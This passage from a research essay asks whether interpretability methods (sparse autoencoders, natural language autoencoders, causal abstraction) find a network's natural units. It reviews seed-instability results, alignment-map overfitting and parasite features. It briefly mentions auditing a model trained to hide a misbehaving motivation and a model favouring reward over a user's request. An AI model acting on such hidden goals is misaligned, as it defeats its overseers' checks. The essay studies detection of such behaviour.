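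This reply makes Uexküll's tick irrelevant, since a tick has no general-purpose abilities. It also risks making the hypothesis impossible to refute. Wentworth says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions. Someone could then dismiss a successful system with strange concepts as not really general, or explain two systems that share no concepts by saying that each uses a different part of the set. Harwood complained that people discussing the hypothesis readily agreed that many systems don't share abstractions but didn't count this as evidence against it.

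The hypothesis can avoid this if researchers measure ability by what a system achieves, without looking at its concepts. It then implies that two systems trained in the same environment for different goals will share most of their abstractions if both succeed at a wide range of tasks. Wentworth accepts this test, and says that a failure to converge across different goals and pressures is one of the clearest things that would falsify the hypothesis. Researchers would also need to say in advance which abstractions an environment contains. Natural latents are useful because researchers can, in principle, calculate them from the environment before training any system, as with the finished grids.

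Harwood also describes a version of the hypothesis, suggested by Alex Altair, that allows for degrees. Small changes in a system's goals might produce only small changes in its abstractions, and only an extremely contrived goal might make them completely different. This version could also be false, but someone would first have to define similarity between goals and between sets of abstractions.

Wentworth's claim that the set is discrete can be tested even on weak systems. It would be wrong if many systems learned about gears and each tracked its own mixture of speed and temperature. But the theorems about natural latents don't rule this out. Anyone who knows a gear's speed and temperature can calculate their sum and difference (in suitable units), and vice versa, so the theorems treat the two pairs as the same latent. Condensation gives a reason to prefer speed and temperature only if other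 observations depend on one and not the other. For example, a metal casing around the gear might warm up with it but never turn. A system that had only observed gears might have no reason to separate speed from temperature.

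## Do interpretability methods find a network's units or create them?

Any method that reports a network's features has to select either quantities like speed and temperature or some of the many possible mixtures of them. Researchers have run the best-tested of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, on the same network many times to see whether it reports the same features each time.

### Why many dictionaries fit the same activations

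An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of amounts $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the entries in those amounts:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the original design, $\sigma$ sets negative amounts to zero, and training minimises the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$. In a newer design called TopK, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest amounts, so no penalty is needed. Neither design accounts for how the network's later layers use $h$.

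Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, and all times are equally common. An SAE that uses one entry at a time could cover the circle with eight directions, three hours apart, starting at midnight. On average, this leaves about 5 per cent of the squared length of $h$ unexplained. Another SAE could start at half past one, or at any other time, and leave the same error. In every case, people could give the entries sensible names, such as "around noon" or "early afternoon". More generally, *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) notes that infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same error and sparsity.

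### The same network, a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a single feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the directions the decoder adds and once for the directions the encoder responds to. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, which allows the two directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

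Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries, trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The description of this feature scored 0.87 out of 1 for how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature's partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

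The 30 per cent figure depends on the design of the SAE as well as on Llama. SAEs trained from different seeds shared fewer features when the dictionary was larger or more entries were active at once, and more when training lasted longer. Dictionaries trained with the original penalty shared more features than TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of small dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement.

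Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. That seems right for any single dictionary, but the network could still have natural units. Different sound methods should arrive at the same natural description, and a method whose own results vary this much may not be sound enough to find one.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

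In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the dictionary instead. They inserted entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace entries the small dictionary already had, but others improved its reconstructions by adding information it had been missing. They then trained a second SAE on the large dictionary, treating each entry as an activation. Many entries turned out to be combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary. So small dictionaries are incomplete, and the entries of large ones aren't basic units.

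In the network that classifies coloured shapes, each of the nine combined entries may be the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. If so, a second SAE can rewrite all nine using only six entries, two for each. It couldn't do this for a template matcher with nine unrelated directions. The split is therefore evidence about how the network arranges its activations, though it doesn't show whether later layers use the parts separately.

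The way a dictionary divides features can also reflect its training objective more than the network. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both apply to "lion", but training penalizes two active entries more than one, so the general entry may stay off. Someone who trusted that entry's label would conclude that the network hadn't represented the first letter.

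Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for basic units by some other method or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. The second option amounts to accepting an SAE as a convenient description.

### What recurs in ninety-six runs

A low average could hide a large difference between features that almost always recur and features that almost never do. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time, and again only the seed varied. They took one run as the reference and gave each of its features a reappearance rate:

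$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the reference run, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in run $k$. The rate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain at least one similar direction. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent.

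The average rate was about 75 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also compared encoders and used other models and larger dictionaries. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

A typical stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while a typical unstable one responded to words beginning with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its description alone 88 per cent of the time. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of word positions, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones.

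To test which features had more effect on GPT-2's predictions, the researchers switched some off, put the altered reconstruction back into the network, and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. This result is more informative than recurrence alone because the SAE's training objective does not include next-word prediction.

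### Are subspaces more natural than features?

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features shared anything across runs. A subspace is the set of all directions made by mixing a few chosen ones, such as a plane within ordinary space. The unstable features effectively occupied a subspace with about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, and the stable ones about 80 per cent. The main axes of the unstable group in one run captured most of what the corresponding axes captured in another. So the individual unstable features varied from run to run, but they occupied much the same subspace.

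An SAE can easily find a set of directions that is only one of many that fit equally well. Suppose some of a network's activations spread evenly over a ten-dimensional subspace, and an SAE covers it with thirty directions. Rotating them all together at random within the subspace gives a set that fits just as well, but each rotated direction has less than a one in four chance of landing within 45 degrees of an original one. In such a case, the subspace is a better candidate for a natural unit than any direction within it. Similarly, in Eisenstat's random walk, two people can describe the same structure without their records matching one for one.

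But SAEs can also learn unstable features when there are definite features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although the subspace itself was similar from seed to seed.

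Reappearance rates can't distinguish these two situations. Interventions might distinguish them, if later layers respond to particular directions in the subspace and not to others nearby. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that all unstable features arise this way. The subspace they found covers more than half the dimensions, which is too coarse to count as a unit of computation. A recurring plane that represents the time of day would be much better evidence.

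Stable features also need not be natural. In the coloured-shape example, the original objective favours the dictionary of nine over the dictionary of six, so every seed could find the same nine entries even if the network used colour and shape separately. In dictionaries trained on GPT-2 with the original penalty, 81 per cent of features were stable and 0.3 per cent were unstable. But these dictionaries explained less of the variation in the activations, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Agreement between seeds shows that the features don't depend on the starting point, but they could still depend on the penalty.

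### Does removing a feature have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so removing them may have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li removed a feature, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Li then removed the feature's partner from an SAE with a different seed and recorded that change, $\delta'$. The effect of the removal carries over if, across 500 images,

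$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}\le 0.25.$$

A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength only just passes.

Of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12 per cent passed at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 per cent at a late layer of SigLIP, and 70 per cent at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used a second dictionary of random directions, so the agreement isn't due to chance. But similar directions weren't enough for a pair to pass, since 208 of the 512 middle-layer pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed.

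Li also tried replacing each feature with a weighted mixture of all the features in the other dictionary. This helped with very few of the pairs whose directions were dissimilar. The time-of-day example may show why. An entry centred on noon is active from half past ten to half past one. The nearest entries in the shifted dictionary are active from nine to noon and from noon to three, so no fixed mixture of them switches on and off at the right times. Even if two dictionaries cover the same subspace, a researcher may not be able to translate an edit from one to the other.

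Different dictionaries might still contain features for the same property, even if the directions don't match. Patil and colleagues suggest something similar for small networks that solve equations from physics. Only 1 to 2 per cent of their features matched between SAE seeds, but some features closely tracked physical quantities, such as the steepness of a temperature curve. Removing these features changed the solution mainly in limited regions. They argue that this localisation is stable even though the features aren't. But they compared separately trained networks, using one SAE for each, so they didn't test whether different dictionaries for the same network have similar effects.

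### Making the seeds agree

Researchers have also tried to make SAEs more consistent. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights when training TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model. Among the features that survived training, the proportion shared between seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

But the penalty also eliminated about 90 per cent of the features. In one setting, 1,699 survived out of 16,384. If 35 per cent of those were shared, that would be about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features would therefore have grown by a much smaller factor than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by choosing a better dictionary size, which they could check by training a small dictionary without the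 penalty.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary with the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so a more stable dictionary needn't be much less accurate. The result provides little new evidence that the features are natural, because the researchers selected them for recurring.

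Agreement between SAEs is not evidence about the network if it comes from how the SAEs were set up. Two SAEs that start from the same seed and see the same data in the same order will agree perfectly, whatever the network is like. Paulo and Belrose mention a milder case, in which another group matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2. The group's SAEs had all started from the same seed, and the matches probably depended on that. Archetypal SAEs, which build their dictionaries from examples in the training data, appeared very stable, but according to Li, later work traced this stability to how the dictionaries were initialised and scored.

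Enforced agreement is better evidence if the resulting features do something that the constraint didn't directly produce. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether adding a feature to the activations pushed the model's text towards the concept in the feature's description. The success rate was 13.0 per cent with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. But only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary had valid descriptions and could be tested, compared with all 300 from the ordinary one. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0 per cent, so the improvement could be small.

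### Plausible features in untrained networks

SAE features often look convincing because people can describe them. To test such descriptions automatically, one language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new examples will activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the descriptions and the SAEs' reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained models.

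A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a pattern for a particular word or group of words. The description of that pattern may be accurate, but the pattern comes from the text, and the network hasn't learned to use it. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a feature corresponds to something people can recognise in the input, not that the feature is natural to the network.

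Recurrence is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their study on a GPT-2 with random parameters, few features were stable, although many descriptions still scored well. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. Abstractness matters because a feature that detects "so as to" and other ways of expressing purpose is harder to explain without training than one that detects only the word "lock", which can arise without it.

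### Descriptions in English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary English, without a dictionary of directions. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced them in May 2026, and auditors now commonly use them to examine models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of a language model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text plays the same role as the list $z$ in an SAE.

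The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to write similar descriptions, and later penalised it for drifting too far. The verbaliser kept the style of Claude's descriptions through the rest of training.

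The verbaliser therefore describes every activation in familiar human concepts, whether or not the network uses anything like them. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn that people can mistake abstractions that an interpretability method introduces for the model's own.

Some of the NLA's claims concern the text the model was reading, so researchers can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training while the share of variation explained by the reconstructions rose from 30–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Removing true claims harmed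 reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the topic were more useful than unrelated ones.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain why in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The text only has to identify an activation for it to be reconstructed, and a false description can do that. People can likewise know exactly who "Tiny" is, even if he is the tallest person in the room. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

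Experiments on open models support this distinction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that began training with entirely implausible descriptions reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found in a test on a larger Qwen model that training more than doubled the variation explained, yet the input didn't support about 90 per cent of the specific claims.

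NLAs can still be very useful. In one test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Auditors with an NLA and no access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other interpretability tools. The SAEs in this test found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motivation behind them.

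Interventions provide some evidence that the words also correspond to something in the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though it may have done so only by promoting the word "mouse". In another experiment, they gave the model a prompt that rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

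The second result is stronger evidence that the model represents something close to reward and uses it to choose an answer. But the model could have a narrower concept, or one that English has no word for, and the description would still be "reward".

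## Can incompatible explanations of one network all pass the tests?

Editing one word of a description tests a single claim about a network. Researchers can test a proposed algorithm much more thoroughly, because it implies what should happen after a change to any of its variables. They make matching changes in the network and check whether it responds in the same way. Incompatible algorithms can pass this test on the same network, so passing every time doesn't establish that the network runs a particular algorithm.

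### How a network can match an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $L$ if there are translations $\tau$, for states, and $\omega$, for interventions, such that

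$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. In words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Suppose a small version of the shape network takes only red or blue circles and triangles as input. The proposed algorithm has two variables, $C$ (1 for blue, 0 for red) and $S$ (1 for triangle, 0 for circle), and outputs both. The network has a layer of two neurons with values $h_1 = C + S$ and $h_2 = C - S$.

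The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. We run the algorithm on a base picture, but give one variable the value it would have for a second picture, the source. For example, if the base is a red triangle and we copy $C$ from a blue circle, the algorithm answers "blue triangle".

To do the same in the network, we have to decide what counts as copying the colour. The neurons are at $(1, -1)$ for the red triangle and $(1, 1)$ for the blue circle. Copying the first neuron changes nothing, and copying the second turns the whole answer into "blue circle". So neither neuron is the colour variable. But we can first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables:

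$$\phi(h_1, h_2) = \left(\frac{h_1+h_2}{2},\ \frac{h_1-h_2}{2}\right) = (C, S).$$

The base becomes $(0, 1)$ and the source $(1, 0)$. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives $(1, 1)$, which translates back to $(2, 0)$, the activation for a real blue triangle. The later layers then output "blue triangle", as the algorithm requires.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such experiments in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. This example has 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and both variables score 100 per cent. In larger networks, researchers usually restrict the alignment map to rotations and train it to maximise this score.

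Researchers use alignment maps because trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, such as each pair containing matching objects. They could not match whole neurons to the variables of the expected algorithm, but rotating the network's activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

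### Many explanations of one tiny network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

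Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs true if only the first is true. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs true if either is true. When exactly one input is true, the first algorithm has the same internal state whichever input it is, while the second has a different state for each. So the two algorithms can't both correctly describe the same part of a network.

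Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by removing each possible combination of neurons and connections and running what was left as a separate network. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

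Some of these explanations can be true together. The circuit test shows that a part of the network can compute XOR alone, but not that the complete network relies on that part. A network can have two such parts, just as a plane can have two engines that can each keep it flying. The logic-gate readings are weaker evidence than the mappings, because Méloux and colleagues checked them against activations without intervening on the network. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, but two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so few experiments could distinguish one mapping from another.

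As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Under 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

By contrast, training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three neurons and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell up to four gates and showed no clear change beyond that. A plausible reason is that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can be left out or reinterpreted.

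They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Multiple valid circuits therefore aren't limited to networks that compute logic gates, although this network is still tiny compared with a language model.

### An alignment map that fits anything

The choice of alignment map can matter more than the choice of network. Suppose the template matcher answers with whichever of its nine neurons (one per combination of colour and shape) has the largest activation. A good test should reject, as an explanation of this network, the algorithm that handles colour and shape separately.

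If the alignment map has to be a rotation, the test does reject it. The obvious rotation measures blue by adding up the three blue neurons. With that rotation, copying the colour of a blue circle into a red triangle subtracts 1/3 from each red neuron and adds 1/3 to each blue neuron. The red-triangle neuron falls from 1 to 2/3 and the blue-triangle neuron rises from 0 to 1/3, so the network still answers "red triangle". No other rotation works for every pair of pictures either.

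Without that restriction, the alignment map can be a lookup table. The table translates the active neuron into a pair such as (red, triangle). We replace "red" with "blue", and the table returns the activation for a blue triangle. The score is 100 per cent, even though only the table separates colour from shape.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. With no limit on the alignment map, any network that meets five conditions matches any algorithm for its task:

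- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the map can act as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, the map can identify which input the network received and compute what the algorithm would do with it. Because every output is reachable, the map can then return an activation that produces the required answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

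They therefore also trained flexible maps on Pythia language models, using sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task at all.

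The theorem doesn't cover those models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. The experiment instead shows that a flexible map can learn the task itself and supply what the network lacks. The map scored low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training data. Flexible maps also don't always succeed in practice. In another of their experiments, on a small network that compared pairs of objects, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map they tried.

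### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. John Searle similarly claimed that a wall runs the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers (1996) describes Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The construction matches a rock's physical conditions between 12:00 and 12:07 to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so we can define A as any condition the rock was in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and B as any condition from the other three minutes. By these definitions, the rock goes through ABABABA.

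Chalmers replied that whether a system runs a program depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, as well as on what it did. If the rock had entered state A in some other way, it would still have to move to B, and Putnam's definitions don't ensure this. But Chalmers found that this requirement was too weak. If a system has a clock, a dial and a record of its inputs, one can define states that satisfy the requirement for any automaton with the same outputs. A machine that always prints zero would then count as running a program that tests for prime numbers and prints zero whatever the result.

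Chalmers's solution was to require the program's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system and able to vary independently. The false cases that remain would require a physical system that grows exponentially. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. He still wanted to exclude these cases, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each step, but left the details open.

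In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, namely that over a limited period, every open system goes through the sequence of states that a program produces on one particular run. This is less of a problem for interpretability, because researchers can intervene on a network and see what it does instead.

The theorem about alignment maps is more of a problem, because interchange interventions already meet the demand that an explanation cover how the system would have behaved under other conditions. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. An alignment map also removes the protection that Chalmers added, which was to require a separate part of the system for each variable. Variables that each have their own neurons meet this requirement, but after an alignment map, each variable can depend on every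 neuron in the layer. Chalmers had warned that the requirement loses its force if an arbitrary function of the whole system can define each part.

Researchers can't go back to whole neurons, because they would miss real variables like the colour variable in the two-neuron example. So they need a rule that allows some alignment maps and excludes others. Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural physical states that would provide such a rule. The template matcher gives a reason to be more hopeful. An unrestricted map makes it look as if the network handles colour separately, but we know from its construction that it doesn't. The test gives the wrong answer here, so its failure doesn't show that there is no right answer.

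### When linear maps mislead

The most common rule is to allow only linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this rule is too loose. They start with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

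In an absurd algorithm, the subject's gender could determine whether the verb is singular or plural. Let $g$ be the added neuron's activation, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let $n$ be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, which is plural when $n$ is above zero. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so $n$ is −1 for each. A linear alignment map can use the coordinates $g$ and $n - g$, which are $(-1, 0)$ for the man and $(1, -2)$ for the woman. If we copy the woman's first coordinate into the sentence about the man, we get $(1, 0)$. Adding these coordinates gives $n = 1 + 0 = 1$, so the verb becomes plural.

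The alignment map created the connection between gender and verb choice that the experiment appears to find in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a model has two such directions and the groups of activations are far enough apart along the first, relative to the spread within each group. Rotations can also produce parasite features, under stricter conditions.

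They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a map made of a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make the subject's gender change the verb. Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, but they also tested one that researchers had considered plausible, adding numbers by carrying. Adding 27 and 64, for example, means carrying a one from the units to the tens. If a model has a variable for the carry, then copying its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone hadn't found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

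Two checks suggest that this variable was a parasite. First, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two directions lined up for real subject-verb agreement. Second, removing both carry directions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The second check isn't conclusive, because removing two random directions reduced accuracy slightly less, and models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way.

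In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related problem they called an interpretability illusion. In their cases, one of the two directions separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that a real variable may also overlap with directions that have no effect, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a finding is false. With parasite features, by contrast, the model may normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes.

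Calling a feature a parasite assumes that there is a fact about what the model uses. In the example of the added neuron, there clearly is one, since the neuron has no outgoing connections. This result therefore weakens the case for treating a high IIA as evidence that a description is natural to the network, but some descriptions could still be natural.

### Reasonable choices that lead to different circuits

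Researchers usually run one method with one set of choices and report the circuit it finds, rather than comparing every explanation that passes a test. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much those choices matter. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and that documentation would be of little use if two competent analysts reached contradictory conclusions about the same system.

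Mahale studied how GPT-2 small works out who received something, as in the mango sentence. He varied seven choices, such as how to measure a circuit's performance and what to put in place of the parts left out. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a simple statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next, at 28 per cent, to a few components in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the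 layers still differed 27.1 per cent of the time. For random circuits of matching sizes, the figure was 38.2 per cent, so the method does detect some structure in the network.

The circuits may be different samples of a single mechanism. Mahale argues against this because two circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than expected by chance. But about a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Circuits that barely do the task would disagree whatever the full model was like. The largest circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time, and differences in their few mistakes are weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism.

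Mahale's study is mainly evidence that current methods are unreliable, much like the finding that sparse autoencoders learn different features from different seeds. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations, because many of the circuits would fail any serious test. The XOR experiments better support the claim that a network can have many equally good explanations, since every explanation counted in them met its criteria perfectly.

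### Which replies save natural descriptions?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one circuit will always have several interpretations if they can differ in their level of detail. This variety is harmless because such interpretations can all be correct, just as we can correctly describe a brain in terms of ion channels or firing neurons. But differences in detail don't explain the XOR case, where Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed.

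They also discuss no longer requiring a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which look very different but make identical predictions. If an explanation only has to support prediction and control, any of the 159 mappings may be good enough. Taking this pragmatic view means accepting a convenient description instead of a natural one. That is risky for someone checking a model for deception, because two explanations that have matched on every test so far may predict different behavior on the next input.

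Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the same problem with alignment maps, because there is no agreed way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. And if people prefer simple explanations only because they are easier to understand, the simplest one is a convenient description, even if everyone chooses it.

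A better argument for linear maps is that a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use a linearly represented variable directly. This argument rests on how networks compute rather than on what researchers prefer. The Pythia experiments fit it, since the score of linear maps rose roughly in step with the largest model's own performance as it learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. But parasite features show that a linear map can still mislead. Allowing only linear maps would also miss some real variables. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol in an activation's direction and its position in the activation's size.

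Another way to get a unique explanation is to define which one counts as correct. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tradition in which the correct explanation keeps the least information that still predicts the system's behaviour as well as possible. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it may leave out what interpretability researchers want to know. For example, the explanation that predicts an XOR network's output has two states, one for each answer, and omits how the network computed that answer.

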